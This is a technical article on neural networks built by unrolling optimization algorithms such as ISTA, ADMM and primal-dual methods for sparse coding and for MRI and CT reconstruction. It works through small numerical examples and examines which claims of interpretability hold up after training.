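# Neural networks built by unrolling optimization algorithms, and how far they can be interpreted

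## What an unrolled network is and what is claimed for it

An unrolled network is a neural network in which each layer carries out one step of a known optimization algorithm. The designer starts with a procedure that repeatedly improves an estimate, fixes the number of repetitions, and turns each one into a layer with adjustable parameters. Training then tunes those parameters on examples. The technique is also called algorithm unrolling or deep unfolding. Engineers use it mostly for inverse problems, which involve recovering a signal or an image from incomplete or noisy measurements. *Algorithm Unrolling* (Monga, Li and Eldar, 2019) reviews applications that include magnetic resonance imaging, ultrasound, deblurring photographs, separating voices in a recording and monitoring power grids.

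In an ordinary deep network, a weight starts as a random number, and training adjusts it to reduce the error on the training examples. In an unrolled network, a weight can start as a threshold or a step size, for example, so it has a meaning before training begins. Many papers describe unrolled networks as interpretable for this reason. But the weight may lose that meaning during training, and preserving it may involve trade-offs.

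### An objective and an algorithm that lowers it

An objective is a function that assigns a number to every candidate answer, with lower numbers for better answers. The first unrolled network, which Gregor and LeCun (2010) described in *Learning Fast Approximations of Sparse Coding*, came from the objective for sparse coding, the task of describing a signal with as few building blocks as possible. Write x for the signal, D for the dictionary (a matrix whose columns are the building blocks) and z for the code, which lists how much of each column to use. The objective is

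½‖x − Dz‖² + α‖z‖₁

The first term is half the squared distance between the signal and its reconstruction Dz. The second is the sum of the absolute values of the code's entries, multiplied by a penalty α, so using any column of D adds to the objective in proportion to the size of its coefficient.

To lower the first term one can take a gradient step. The gradient of a function is the list of its slopes, one for each adjustable number, and a gradient step moves each number a little way downhill. Here the gradient is Dᵀ(Dz − x), which amounts to comparing the part of the signal that remains unexplained with each column in turn. The penalty term needs other treatment because it has a kink at zero, where no slope exists. The remedy is soft-thresholding: pull every coefficient towards zero by a fixed amount θ, and set to exactly zero any coefficient that lay within θ of it. The iterative shrinkage-thresholding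 algorithm, or ISTA, alternates the two moves:

z ← h_θ( z − (1/L) Dᵀ(Dz − x) ), with θ = α/L

Here h_θ is soft-thresholding and 1/L is the step size. L must be at least the largest eigenvalue of DᵀD, which grows with the overlap between the columns of D; with longer steps the algorithm can overshoot. The gradient part pulls the estimate towards the measurements, and people who work on inverse problems call it the data-consistency step. The thresholding part, which they call the proximal step, pulls the estimate towards what they assume about the answer, in this case sparsity.

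In an example small enough to work by hand, the dictionary D has columns (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), and the signal is (2, 0). The signal is twice the first column, so the true code is (2, 0). The largest eigenvalue of DᵀD is 1.6, so the step size is 1/1.6, and a penalty of 0.1 gives a threshold of 0.1/1.6 = 0.0625.

The code starts at (0, 0), so the reconstruction is zero and the gradient step matches the whole signal against both columns, giving 2 and 1.2. The step size scales these to 1.25 and 0.75, and soft-thresholding subtracts 0.0625 from each, for a code of (1.19, 0.69). The second column has a large coefficient only because it points in roughly the same direction as the first. The reconstruction is now (1.60, 0.55), which leaves an error of (0.40, −0.55). This error's match is 0.40 with the first column and −0.20 with the second, so the next iteration begins to correct the code by raising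 the first coefficient and lowering the second.

| Iteration | Code | Reconstruction | Objective |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| start | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | 2.00 |
| 1 | (1.19, 0.69) | (1.60, 0.55) | 0.419 |
| 2 | (1.38, 0.50) | (1.68, 0.40) | 0.320 |
| 3 | (1.52, 0.36) | (1.73, 0.29) | 0.265 |
| minimizer | (1.9, 0) | (1.9, 0) | 0.195 |

ISTA approaches the minimizer slowly: the second coefficient reaches exactly zero only at the tenth iteration. The minimizer also differs from the true code. The code (2, 0) reproduces the signal perfectly and still has an objective value of 0.200, because taking 0.1 off the coefficient saves more in penalty than it adds in error. (Anyone who checks the arithmetic against the tutorial by Monga and colleagues should know that their printed formula uses the whole penalty as the threshold, where it should be the penalty divided by L. With the printed version the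 example settles at (1.84, 0).)

### From iterations to layers

Multiply out the ISTA update, collect the terms, and it becomes

z ← h_θ( Wx + Sz ), with W = (1/L)Dᵀ and S = I − (1/L)DᵀD

where I is the identity matrix. This has the form of a neural-network layer: matrices multiply the inputs, the results add up, and a fixed nonlinear function acts on each number separately. In the example, S has 0.375 on its diagonal and −0.375 off it, so each positive coefficient pushes the other one down in proportion to its own size. Gregor and LeCun call S the mutual inhibition matrix. It lets two similar columns compete to explain the same piece of signal, which a single layer without S cannot do.

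A network made of K copies of this layer computes exactly the same result as K iterations of ISTA. To make the network trainable, the designer treats W, S and θ as parameters to be learned instead of fixing them at values computed from the dictionary. The layers can share these parameters, or each layer can have its own. If they are shared, the two-column example has ten trainable numbers.

Training minimizes a second function, the training loss, which is easy to confuse with the objective. Gregor and LeCun first computed the optimal code for each training signal with a conventional solver. They then adjusted the parameters to reduce the squared distance between that code and the last layer's output. The objective enters this loss only through the target codes, and the codes from earlier layers do not appear in it.

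### Speed first, interpretability later

Gregor and LeCun wanted to speed up recognition systems built on sparse coding, which were too slow for real-time use because they had to solve a separate optimization problem for every patch of an image. They tested their network, LISTA (for "learned ISTA"), on patches of 10 by 10 pixels from natural photographs, with dictionaries of 100 and 400 columns. With the smaller dictionary, one iteration of LISTA came as close to the optimal code as 18 iterations of FISTA, an accelerated form of ISTA. With the larger, it came as close as 35. They summarized this as a speedup of roughly twenty times. They also unrolled coordinate descent, an algorithm that updates one coefficient at a time. A classifier of handwritten digits had an error rate of 1.42% when given codes from ten iterations of the unrolled version, against 1.33% with exact codes.

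Gregor and LeCun argued that a few learned steps can beat a well-designed algorithm because their network has to work only on signals like those in the training set. They described this as "carefully carving the solution of a restricted problem of interest". ISTA with its own weights is guaranteed to converge to the optimal code if it runs long enough, but a trained network is not guaranteed to get any closer when it runs for more steps than it had in training. Gregor and LeCun did not present the network as easier to understand than any other.

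The argument that unrolled networks are interpretable came with the spread of deep learning into signal processing. By 2019, the review by Monga and colleagues had "interpretable" in its subtitle, ahead of "efficient". They reason that people derive iterative algorithms from a model of the physical process, so they know what each operation is for. Generic deep networks have no such derivation, which matters in medicine and autonomous driving, where someone has to work out in advance how a system might fail. An unrolled network inherits its structure from the algorithm, so, they argue, the trained network can be read as the same algorithm with better parameters. A table in the review rates iterative algorithms and unrolled networks "High" on interpretability and generic networks "Low".

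Those ratings are the reviewers' judgement and were not tested by experiment, for instance by asking engineers to predict the failures of both kinds of network. The textbook *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) nonetheless credits the review with demonstrating that unrolled networks are more interpretable than generic ones. Melnyk and Neumayer (2026), in *Data-driven Regularization for Inverse Problems*, lecture notes that include a chapter on unrolling, are more cautious about learned methods in general. They warn that adding machine learning to classical methods often sacrifices explainability or convergence guarantees, so that an apparent abnormality in a medical scan, for example, could be an artifact of the method.

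### Four claims under one word

"Interpretable" runs together at least four claims about an unrolled network, and the two-column example is enough to pull them apart.

The weakest claim is that the architecture follows an algorithm. Anyone can confirm this from the network diagram, and training cannot make it false, because training changes the parameters but not the architecture. The claim also excludes very little, since Monga and colleagues themselves point out that a conventional multilayer network, which alternates linear maps and nonlinear functions, can be read as some iterative algorithm yet to be identified. If generic networks also meet this criterion, it cannot justify rating unrolled networks "High" and generic ones "Low".

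A stronger claim is that each parameter has a role. Shlezinger, Segarra and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Unfolding*, sort the parameters of an iterative algorithm into two groups. Objective parameters, such as the dictionary and the penalty, determine which answer counts as best. Solver settings, such as the step size, often affect only how fast the algorithm reaches its answer if it runs until it converges. If it stops after K steps, they also affect the answer. In untrained ISTA, one can trace every entry of W, S and θ back to these quantities. LISTA instead learns W and S as free matrices, and its training loss does not force them to come from the same dictionary.

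Many descriptions of unrolling also present each intermediate state as a partial answer. Shlezinger and colleagues describe the iterations as passing along progressively improved estimates of the final decision. This is literally true of ISTA. Every row of the table above holds a code in the same units as the final one, so one can multiply it by the dictionary and compare the result with the signal. The middle layers of an ordinary image classifier can't be checked this way. Partial answers can still mislead, since after one iteration the second column has a coefficient of 0.69, although the signal contains none of that column. And when the training loss depends only on the last layer, the outputs of earlier layers may no longer be estimates at all.

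The strongest claim is that the output minimizes a stated objective. *A Constrained Optimization Perspective of Unrolled Transformers* (2026) summarizes the usual reasoning. The designer builds the network as a descent algorithm, so its forward pass (the computation from input to output) should decrease the objective "by construction". But the network can decrease the objective without reaching its minimum. For example, three untrained layers that each compute an exact ISTA step only bring the objective down to 0.265, while its minimum is 0.195.

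The minimum is also not always what the user wants. If the two-column network is trained on true codes instead of minimizers, a perfect result is (2, 0), which is better for the user but has a higher objective value. Shlezinger and colleagues list this mismatch among the field's persistent difficulties. The objective is typically a surrogate for the real task, and the penalty on absolute values is itself a surrogate for the number of nonzero coefficients, which is far harder to minimize. A network can therefore become more accurate by departing from its objective, and this may explain some of the reported gains from unrolling.

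### Generic and specific interpretability

Zhang, von Seeger and colleagues (2026), in *Specific Algorithmic Interpretability of Neural Networks*, name the most important of these differences. They call an interpretation generic if it fits every member of a family of networks, whatever their parameter values. It identifies the algorithmic template that the architecture follows. An interpretation is specific if it depends on the parameter values, so that different values correspond to different explicit operations and one can state which algorithm a particular trained network carries out. For example, a sparse-coding network can still be interpreted as performing sparse inference after training has changed its dictionary. This interpretation is generic because it would fit any other dictionary too. Zhang and colleagues classify most interpretations in the unrolling literature as generic, along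 with those that treat the blocks of a transformer (the architecture behind large language models) as steps in optimizing an objective.

A network that starts as an exact copy of an algorithm has a specific interpretation, but ordinary training can remove it and leave only the generic one. The architecture still matches an interpretable algorithm, while the trained parameters may no longer match it. Zhang and colleagues call this discrepancy the algorithmic alignment gap.

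The two-column dictionary gives a simple example in which the gap appears without any loss of accuracy on the training data. Suppose that the network has a single layer, that every training signal is a positive multiple of the first column, and that training produces weights that copy the first coordinate of the signal into the first coefficient and discard the rest, with a threshold of 0.1. For the signal (2, 0), this layer outputs the exact minimizer, (1.9, 0), which ISTA has not reached after ten iterations. The layer is also exact on every other training signal. It still has the form of an ISTA layer, but its weights no longer contain the second column. For the signal (1.2, 1.6), which is twice that column, it outputs (1.1, 0), with an objective value of 1.395, about seven times the minimum. Testing the layer on new multiples of the first column would not reveal this error. This is an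 extreme case of Gregor and LeCun's restricted problem, since ignoring the second column makes the layer fast on the training signals but also stops it from behaving like ISTA on others.

How often trained networks end up in such a state is an empirical question. Zhang and colleagues argue that standard training generally loses the specific interpretation because no constraint ties the learned parameters to the original ones. In their own experiments on texture classification, they start from an exact algorithm and fine-tune the network close to it. Even then, they say only that the trained network "roughly retains" its original interpretation.

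## Choosing the objective and the algorithm to unroll

In an inverse problem, the signal x itself is unknown, whereas in the sparse-coding example only its code was unknown. A scanner or camera records measurements y of an image x, and the designer models them as y = Ax + noise. The matrix A, called the forward operator, turns any candidate image into the measurements it would produce without noise.

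### The objective for an inverse problem

The standard objective has the same two-part form as before:

½‖Ax − y‖² + λR(x)

The first part, the data-fit term, compares the predicted measurements with the recorded ones and comes from the physics of the measurement. In computed tomography (CT), each entry of Ax is the density of the body added up along the path of one X-ray beam. In deblurring, A replaces each pixel by a weighted average of its neighbours. Squaring the distance amounts to assuming that the noise is Gaussian and equally strong in every measurement, since the term is then smallest at the most likely image. That assumption is doubtful for a low-dose CT scan, in which the detector counts few photons.

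Data fit alone rarely determines the image. With fewer measurements than pixels, infinitely many images can fit perfectly, and even with enough measurements, a little noise may greatly change the best-fitting image. The second part, R(x), therefore penalizes images that the designer considers implausible. One common choice favours sparsity. Another, total variation, adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels and so favours flat patches with few edges. The number λ sets how much misfit to accept for a more plausible image. Designers cannot derive R from how the scanner works, and it is the part they most often leave to training.

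### What each algorithm puts into a layer

Several algorithms can minimize this objective. They separate its two terms in different ways, so unrolling them gives layers with different components.

**Proximal gradient descent** is the general form of ISTA. It first takes a gradient step on the data-fit term, v = x − μAᵀ(Ax − y), where μ is the step size. The proximal step then replaces v with the image u that minimizes ½‖u − v‖² + μλR(u), which is a more plausible image that stays close to v. If R is the sum of absolute values, the proximal step is soft-thresholding. If the designer assumes only that x looks like a natural photograph, the proximal step has no formula, so the designer trains a small network to perform it. Each layer passes one image to the next.

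**ADMM**, the alternating direction method of multipliers, suits penalties that apply to a filtered version of the image, Dx, instead of the image itself. It introduces a separate variable z to stand for Dx and then makes the two agree. Each iteration has three updates:

- x ← the minimizer of ½‖Ax − y‖² + (ρ/2)‖Dx − z + β‖²
- z ← shrink(Dx + β)
- β ← β + η(Dx − z)

The x update finds an image that fits the measurements while keeping its filtered version, Dx, close to z. The z update applies the prior, for example by soft-thresholding. The multiplier β accumulates the disagreement between Dx and z, which pushes them together in later iterations.

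*ADMM-Net* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2017) turned these updates into layers for MRI. The network learns the filters, the weights ρ and η, and the shape of the shrinkage function, which it represents as a piecewise linear curve. Before training, it can match ADMM exactly. ADMM uses the same filters D throughout, but Yang and colleagues let the filters in the x update differ from those in the z update "to increase the network capacity". β then adds up the differences between z and one filtered image, while the x update pulls a differently filtered image towards z. The layers are still connected as in ADMM, but there may no longer be a single constraint for β to enforce.

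They also unrolled a second form of ADMM, in which z is a copy of the image itself. With 15 iterations, it reached a peak signal-to-noise ratio of 38.03 decibels, against 37.01 for the form above. An increase of 10 decibels means a tenfold drop in mean squared error. How an objective is split can therefore matter, although the two networks also differ in their learned filters. Starting from the exact algorithm mattered much less, since the same network reached 37.97 decibels with random starting values.

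**Primal-dual methods** keep a second variable, h, in the space of the measurements. For the data-fit term above, the primal-dual hybrid gradient algorithm (PDHG) works as follows:

- h ← (h + σ(Ax̄ − y)) / (1 + σ)
- x ← prox(x − τAᵀh)
- x̄ ← x + γ(x − previous x)

Here prox is the proximal step for R, σ and τ are step sizes, and x̄ is an extrapolation of x. The first line makes h a running weighted average of the misfit Ax̄ − y. Once the algorithm has converged, h equals the misfit.

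Adler and Öktem (2017), in *Learned Primal-dual Reconstruction*, unrolled ten iterations of PDHG for CT in two ways. Their Learned PDHG replaces the two proximal steps (one of which is part of the formula for h) with small convolutional networks and keeps the rest of the algorithm. Their Learned Primal-Dual also drops most of the remaining structure. Its networks can combine their inputs freely, each iteration has its own networks, and five primal and five dual arrays pass between layers instead of one of each. They trained both on simulated scans of random ellipses and tested them on a standard artificial image of a head.

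| Method | Score (dB) | Parameters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Total variation, 1,000 iterations of PDHG | 28.06 | 1 |
| Learned PDHG | 28.32 | 24,000 |
| Learned Primal (h fixed to the misfit) | 36.97 | 120,000 |
| Learned Primal-Dual | 38.28 | 240,000 |

Keeping the algorithm's form seems to lower the score by ten decibels here, but Learned Primal-Dual also has ten times as many parameters, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the form. Learned Primal, in the third row, is more informative. It sets h equal to the misfit in every layer, which gives h an exact meaning again, and scores only 1.3 decibels below Learned Primal-Dual.

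Adler and Öktem note that with suitable parameters Learned Primal-Dual reproduces PDHG, gradient descent and several other methods, and they offer this as a reason to expect good accuracy. This flexibility is a drawback for interpretability, because it is hard to tell from the architecture which algorithm the network implements after training. Researchers still use the design for tomography, for example in *Single-View Tomographic Reconstruction Using Learned Primal Dual* (2025) and *Enabling self-supervised learned primal dual with Noise2Inverse* (2026).

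### One layer of a variational network for MRI

An MRI scanner records Fourier coefficients, each of which gives the strength of one wave pattern across the whole image. Recording all of them is slow, so an accelerated scan records perhaps a quarter. Filling the gaps with zeros and transforming back gives an image with overlapping ghost copies of the anatomy. Modern scanners also have several receiver coils, each with a sensitivity map that describes how strongly it detects signal from different parts of the body. The forward operator A therefore multiplies the image by each coil's map, takes the Fourier transform of each result and discards the coefficients that the scanner skipped.

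Hammernik, Klatzer and colleagues (2017), in *Learning a Variational Network for Reconstruction of Accelerated MRI Data*, unrolled ten steps of gradient descent on the objective. Sriram, Zbontar and colleagues (2020), in *End-to-End Variational Networks for Accelerated MRI Reconstruction*, write one layer of such a network as

x ← x − ηA*(Ax − y) + CNN(x)

where A* is the version of Aᵀ for complex numbers and CNN is a convolutional network. The layer does the following:

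1. It multiplies the current image by each sensitivity map, which gives the image that each coil would see.
2. It takes the Fourier transform of each coil's image.
3. At the positions that the scanner sampled, it subtracts the recorded values. The other positions become zero.
4. It transforms these differences back and combines the coils into a single error image.
5. It subtracts η times the error image from x. This completes the data-consistency step.
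6. It also passes the original x through the CNN and adds the result. This is the learned image correction, which takes the place of a gradient step on R.

A two-pixel image shows what the data-consistency step and the CNN each contribute. Let the true values be (3, 1). Up to a scale factor, the Fourier coefficients are the sum, 4, and the difference, 2. Suppose the scanner records only the sum. Filling in zero for the difference gives (2, 2), which already fits the data, so the data-consistency step changes nothing. If the CNN then adds (0.9, −0.7), the image becomes (2.9, 1.3) and the sum rises to 4.2. In the next layer, a data-consistency step with η = 1 takes 0.1 off each pixel, leaving (2.8, 1.2) before the next learned correction. The sum is 4 again, but the difference of 1.6 came entirely from the CNN, and data-consistency steps cannot correct it. In a real scan, the coils together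 give some information about the skipped coefficients, and the learned correction has to supply the rest.

| Component | Source | Hammernik and colleagues | Sriram and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fourier transform | physics | fixed | fixed |
| Sampled positions | scan settings | fixed | fixed |
| Sensitivity maps | physics of the coils | computed beforehand | estimated by a learned network |
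| Weight of the data-consistency step | balance between the terms | learned for each layer | learned for each layer |
| Image correction | belief about images | learned filters and curves | learned U-Net |
| Total parameters | | 131,050 | about 30 million |

The two image corrections differ in structure as well as size. Each layer of Hammernik and colleagues' network applies 48 filters to the image, passes each response through a learned curve, applies the same filters in reverse and adds up the results. Because every filter appears twice, the correction is exactly the gradient of a penalty on the filter responses. Hammernik and colleagues integrated the learned curves to plot the penalties, and found that some were close to the absolute value used in sparse models while others had shapes associated with sharpening. The assumption about images can therefore still be read from the network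 after training, although each of the ten layers has a different one.

Sriram and colleagues replaced the filters with a U-Net, a much larger convolutional network that processes the image at several scales. In their comparison, most of the gain in image quality came with this change. A U-Net is not, in general, the gradient of any function, so there is no penalty to plot. Its correction still takes the place of the gradient of R in the update, but it keeps nothing else of that gradient's meaning.

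Sriram and colleagues also train a network to estimate the sensitivity maps, which are part of the physical model. Conventional software estimates these maps from the central Fourier coefficients, and does so badly when a fast scan records few of them. Their layers work on Fourier coefficients instead of images, so the data-consistency step can compare each coil's current coefficients directly with the recorded ones, without using the learned maps. They present this form as a rewriting of the layer above, but the rewriting is exact only for a single coil. With several coils, the layer omits an operation that would keep them consistent with one another, so the intermediate coefficients may not correspond to any single image.

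### A comparison of design choices

Most papers on unrolling introduce one network and compare it with older methods, so they give little guidance on which choices matter. In *Comprehensive Examination of Unrolled Networks for Solving Linear Inverse Problems* (2025), Chen, Chen and colleagues varied the choices one at a time. They used greyscale patches of 50 by 50 pixels from ImageNet photographs, with 18,000 for training, 4,500 for validation and 2,500 for testing. In the main experiments, each measurement was a randomly weighted sum of all the pixels in a patch, and the number of measurements ranged from 10% to 40% of the number of pixels.

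They unrolled four algorithms, each with a small convolutional denoiser as the learned component:

- projected gradient descent, a proximal gradient method in which R only separates natural images from all others;
- Nesterov's method, which adds momentum;
- approximate message passing (AMP), which suits random measurements like these;
- their own Deep Memory Unrolled Network (DeMUN), in which every step uses a weighted sum of the data-fit gradients from all steps so far, with learned weights.

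They trained each network with two losses. One is the error of the final estimate, and the other is the sum of the errors of the estimates after every step. The scores below are in decibels and are for 40% sampling.

| Algorithm | Final-estimate loss: 5 / 15 / 30 steps | All-estimates loss: 5 / 15 / 30 steps |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Projected gradient | 30.85 / 30.53 / 30.33 | 31.33 / 32.52 / 32.33 |
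| Nesterov | 30.43 / 26.47 / 29.95 | 30.60 / 31.47 / 31.15 |
| AMP | 24.07 / 24.71 / 22.66 | 30.70 / 32.72 / 32.87 |
| DeMUN | 31.70 / 30.20 / 31.31 | 31.87 / 33.68 / 34.05 |

The loss mattered at least as much as the algorithm. Scoring every estimate, rather than only the last, gave a better final image in all 48 combinations of algorithm, sampling rate and number of steps. When only the final estimate of a 30-step DeMUN was scored, the estimates barely improved over the first twenty steps. Hammernik and colleagues similarly found that the image in their MRI network did not improve steadily from layer to layer, but they chose not to train for steady improvement because they expected it to make the network less flexible. On Chen and colleagues' patches, at least, networks whose layers produced meaningful intermediate estimates also produced better final images.

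The speed of the original algorithm did not reliably predict how well its unrolled version performed. Nesterov's method converges faster than plain gradient descent on convex problems, but with the all-estimates loss and 15 or 30 steps, its unrolled version scored lower than unrolled projected gradient descent at every sampling rate. Convergence guarantees assume a known objective and an exact proximal step, which a trained denoiser does not provide.

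DeMUN did better than the other methods with the all-estimates loss. Chen and colleagues expected this because DeMUN contains those methods as special cases. They recommend it partly because the user no longer has to choose an algorithm, but it has the same drawback as Learned Primal-Dual. To find out which algorithm a trained 30-step DeMUN follows, one would have to examine 495 learned weights as well as 30 denoisers.

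The remaining experiments used DeMUN with shortcut connections, which add each denoiser's input to its output. These connections raised the 30-step score from 34.05 to 34.86. Going from 5 steps to 30 had raised the score from 32.52. Deepening the denoisers mattered less. The 30-step network scored 34.44 with 3 middle layers and 34.95 with 15. Noise removed most of the benefit of extra steps. At the highest noise level, the network scored 26.27 with 30 steps and 26.07 with 5.

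These results come from tiny images, and the comparison leaves out ADMM and primal-dual methods. Its only test of whether a trained network still follows the algorithm it came from is the scores of intermediate estimates.

### Two ways to go wrong

An unrolled network can start from an objective whose minimizer is the wrong answer, or it can have too few steps to reach the minimizer. Before training, one can tell these problems apart by running the original algorithm on examples with known answers, once for K steps and once until it converges. In the two-column example of sparse coding, the code after three iterations was 0.52 away from the minimizer, and the minimizer was 0.10 away from the true code, so most of the error came from stopping early.

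More iterations cannot help if the converged answer is poor. Its errors tend to resemble the kind of image R favors. Hammernik and colleagues reconstructed knee scans with a refinement of total variation, and at fourfold acceleration parts of the images looked "cartoonish", with smooth patches where tissue has texture. The data-fit term can also be at fault, as with the badly estimated sensitivity maps. But a more realistic physical model doesn't always improve the result. On Adler and Öktem's simulated abdominal scans, Learned Primal-Dual scored 43.91 decibels with a more realistic model of X-ray absorption and 44.11 with the simpler linear model.

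Training a network on true images can compensate for a poor objective, but the training loss is also only a stand-in for image quality. Adler and Öktem found their reconstructions too smooth and suspected that the squared-error loss was the cause. When several textures are compatible with the measurements, the reconstruction with the lowest expected squared error is their average, which has less texture than any of them.

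If the algorithm stops early, its answer depends on the step size, the starting point and the number of steps, but this isn't always harmful. Gradient descent on the data-fit term recovers strongly measured features first and weakly measured ones later. Noise affects the weakly measured ones most, so stopping in time keeps some of it out. Hammernik and colleagues mention this benefit in deriving their network. Shlezinger and colleagues add that stopping short of the objective's minimum need not make the result worse, because the objective is only a surrogate.

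After training, the two problems are much harder to separate, since the same parameters compensate for both. Yang and colleagues found that the error of ADMM-Net fell quickly up to about ten iterations and only slightly after that. Such a plateau would suggest convergence in a conventional solver, but in a trained network it shows only that extra layers have stopped improving accuracy. If every layer has learned its own R, there may be no single objective for the layers to minimize. The image from Adler and Öktem's ten-iteration network stayed very bad until the eighth iteration, whereas a conventional solver's image after seven of ten iterations is usually not much worse than its final one.

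## Deciding which parts of the algorithm to learn

After choosing an objective, an algorithm and a number of steps, the designer must decide which quantities training can change. Shlezinger and colleagues distinguish four designs. The table shows one layer of each for sparse coding. Here x is again the signal, D the dictionary, z the code, α the penalty and h soft-thresholding. T is one unaltered step of the algorithm, and Δ and N are neural networks. The subscript k marks whatever can differ from layer to layer.

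| What training adjusts | One layer |
| --- | --- |
| Solver settings | z ← h(z − μₖDᵀ(Dz − x)), with threshold μₖα |
| Objective parameters | z ← h(W₁ₖx + W₂ₖz), with threshold θₖ |
| A correction to each step | z ← T(z) + Δₖ(z, x) |
| Whole steps | z ← Nₖ(z, x) |

### What remains readable in each design

If training adjusts only the solver settings, every operation of ISTA stays in place. A ten-layer network has ten trainable numbers, the step sizes μₖ. One can read off the dictionary and the penalty, and compute at every layer how much of the signal is still unexplained. The network can often handle a new problem without retraining. In an example from Shlezinger and colleagues, a network trained to configure a base station's antennas often still works when the number of antennas changes. But the step sizes do not show directly whether the network still reaches the minimizer, because training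 may choose steps longer than 1/L, the largest that ISTA's guarantee covers.

LISTA is the standard example of learning the objective's parameters. Shlezinger and colleagues interpret each layer as a step on its own objective, with its own dictionary and penalty. They call this interpretability "structural here rather than global", because nothing ties the layers' objectives to a single problem. Even this layer-by-layer interpretation may not hold for LISTA. In ISTA, I − W₂ equals DᵀD/L, which is symmetric, as the matrix of second derivatives of any smooth function must be. Training can make W₂ asymmetric, and then the part of the layer before the thresholding is not a gradient step, with a single step size, on any objective.

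With a learned correction, the layer computes the classical step and then adjusts it. Shlezinger and colleagues give the example of an algorithm for setting the transmission powers in a wireless network. For each user i, the classical algorithm computes a weight wᵢ, and the unrolled version replaces it with aᵢwᵢ + bᵢ, where two neural networks supply aᵢ and bᵢ. An engineer can compare the two weights to see how large the correction was, but not why the networks produced it. The formula also doesn't limit the size of the correction. If aᵢ is zero, the classical weight has no effect, so an engineer can tell only from the trained values whether the original algorithm still matters.

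DeepSIC, a network for receivers that pick up several users' transmissions at once, replaces whole steps of an algorithm. The original algorithm keeps a probability for every symbol that each user might have sent. It improves these probabilities by subtracting the interference it expects from the other users, assuming that the channel is linear and the noise Gaussian. DeepSIC instead updates the probabilities with small neural networks, one per user and iteration, which can also learn nonlinear channels. The quantities that pass between layers still have the form of probabilities, so one can inspect and score them. The calculation inside each network is opaque, and one can't tell from the architecture whether it subtracts interference or does something else.

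### The four designs on one problem

Shlezinger and colleagues compared the designs on robust principal component analysis, which splits a matrix X into two parts, V + ΨY. V has low rank, so all its columns are mixtures of a few patterns. Y has few nonzero entries, and Ψ is a known transform. In a surveillance video, V could be the static background and ΨY the people walking past.

The algorithm writes V as a product LRᵀ of two thin matrices. Each iteration subtracts the current LRᵀ from X, undoes the transform and soft-thresholds the result to get Y. It then takes a scaled gradient step on L and another on R. The researchers unrolled ten iterations and tested the networks on simulated 1,000 by 1,000 matrices, in which V had rank 5 and Y had nonzero values in 10% of its entries.

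| What training adjusts | In this experiment | Trainable parameters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Solver settings | two step sizes and a threshold per layer | 30 |
| Objective parameters | the same settings, and a separate Ψ for each layer | 30, plus ten transforms |
| A correction to each step | the same settings, and a two-layer convolutional network per layer that corrects L and R | 3 million |
| Whole steps | a two-layer convolutional network in place of Ψ | 10 million |

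When the networks had the correct objective, all four reached roughly the same error after ten layers. The untrained algorithm, with hand-tuned settings, needed more than 100,000 iterations to converge. Learning thirty numbers was therefore enough to get the speedup, and learning millions more did not improve accuracy.

The researchers then gave the networks a noisy version of the objective's parameters. The network that could relearn Ψ was now clearly the most accurate. The network with convolutional replacements used the objective only for its starting values, but had difficulty moving away from them. All four still did much better than the untrained algorithm.

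The second test favours learning the objective's parameters because the researchers introduced the fault there. It also compares only reconstruction errors. One would have to compare the ten learned transforms with the true Ψ to find out whether they had recovered it or merely compensated for the wrong one.

### LISTA and the coupling of its matrices

LISTA has been the main subject of theory about learned parameters. With W₁ and W₂ for the original network's W and S, its layer is z ← h_θ( W₁x + W₂z ). Monga and colleagues listed among the open questions about LISTA that it is hard to get a sense of what its optimal parameters look like. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Theoretical Linear Convergence of Unfolded ISTA and its Practical Weights and Thresholds*, gave a partial answer. They assumed that each signal is exactly x = Dz*, without noise, and that the true code z* has at most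 s nonzero coefficients of limited size, where s is at least 2. If the layers' outputs converge to z* uniformly over all such codes, and the matrices W₂ stay bounded, then with increasing depth

W₂ − (I − W₁D) → 0 and θ → 0.

A simplified version of the proof shows where both conditions come from. Suppose the network has already reached the true code. The next layer must leave it there. Soft-thresholding moves each nonzero coefficient towards zero by θ, so on those coefficients

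z* = (W₁D + W₂)z* − θ sign(z*).

The same equation must hold for the code 2z*. Doubling the code doubles every term except the last, since the signs stay the same, so both equations can hold only if θ is zero. Then W₁D + W₂ must leave every sparse code unchanged, so it is the identity and W₂ = I − W₁D.

This rules out some of the strange solutions that training could produce. The earlier example of a layer that ignored the second column is consistent with the theorem, because that layer fails to converge for codes that use the column. The theorem applies only to networks that work on all sparse codes, but a training set may contain just a few kinds.

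Chen and colleagues then built the condition into the network. Substituting it into the update, and writing Wᵀ for W₁, gives the coupled version:

z ← h_θ( z + Wᵀ(x − Dz) )

This makes the layer easier to interpret because the true dictionary D appears in it again, and x − Dz is the unexplained part of the signal, as in ISTA. The layer learns W, which determines how to attribute that part to the columns of D. The theorem doesn't require W to equal D.

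If the codes are sparse enough, the coupled network has parameters for which the error after k layers is at most sBe^(−ck) + Cσ. Here B limits the size of the coefficients, σ limits the noise, and c and C depend on D and s. Without noise, the bound shrinks by a constant factor per layer (linear convergence). ISTA generally converges more slowly than that at first, and it converges to the minimizer instead of the true code. It uses a single penalty, and a larger penalty speeds up convergence but makes the answer less accurate. A learned network can instead start with large thresholds and reduce them from layer to layer.

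Chen and colleagues tested this with 16-layer networks, a random 250 × 500 dictionary, and codes in which each coefficient had a 10% chance of being nonzero. They first trained ordinary LISTA, without the coupling, on noiseless signals. The difference between W₂ and I − W₁D fell towards zero in the deeper layers, and so did the thresholds. Adding the coupling made the layers more readable, and the network still matched LISTA's final accuracy with a third of the parameters. The outputs of its intermediate layers were also more accurate than LISTA's.

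They also tested photographs, whose codes are only approximately sparse, using a network that combined the coupling with a rule that exempts the largest coefficients from thresholding. It scored 28.25 decibels with 20% sampling and 36.39 with 60%, compared with 28.17 and 35.99 for ordinary LISTA.

### One learned layer by hand

The two-column dictionary from the first section has an inverse, so it allows an extreme version of the coupled layer. This version sets Wᵀ = D⁻¹, which has rows (1, −0.75) and (0, 1.25), and uses a threshold of 0.02. The first row gives zero when applied to the second column, (0.6, 0.8), and the second row gives zero when applied to the first column, so the coefficients no longer interfere with each other.

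For the signal (2, 0), the matrix gives (2, 0), and the threshold reduces this to (1.98, 0). This single-layer output is closer to the true code than (1.9, 0), the minimizer of the written objective, but its objective value is higher, at 0.198 compared with 0.195.

Learning has changed which problem the layer solves. Its output is the exact minimizer of a different objective:

½‖D⁻¹(x − Dz)‖² + 0.02‖z‖₁

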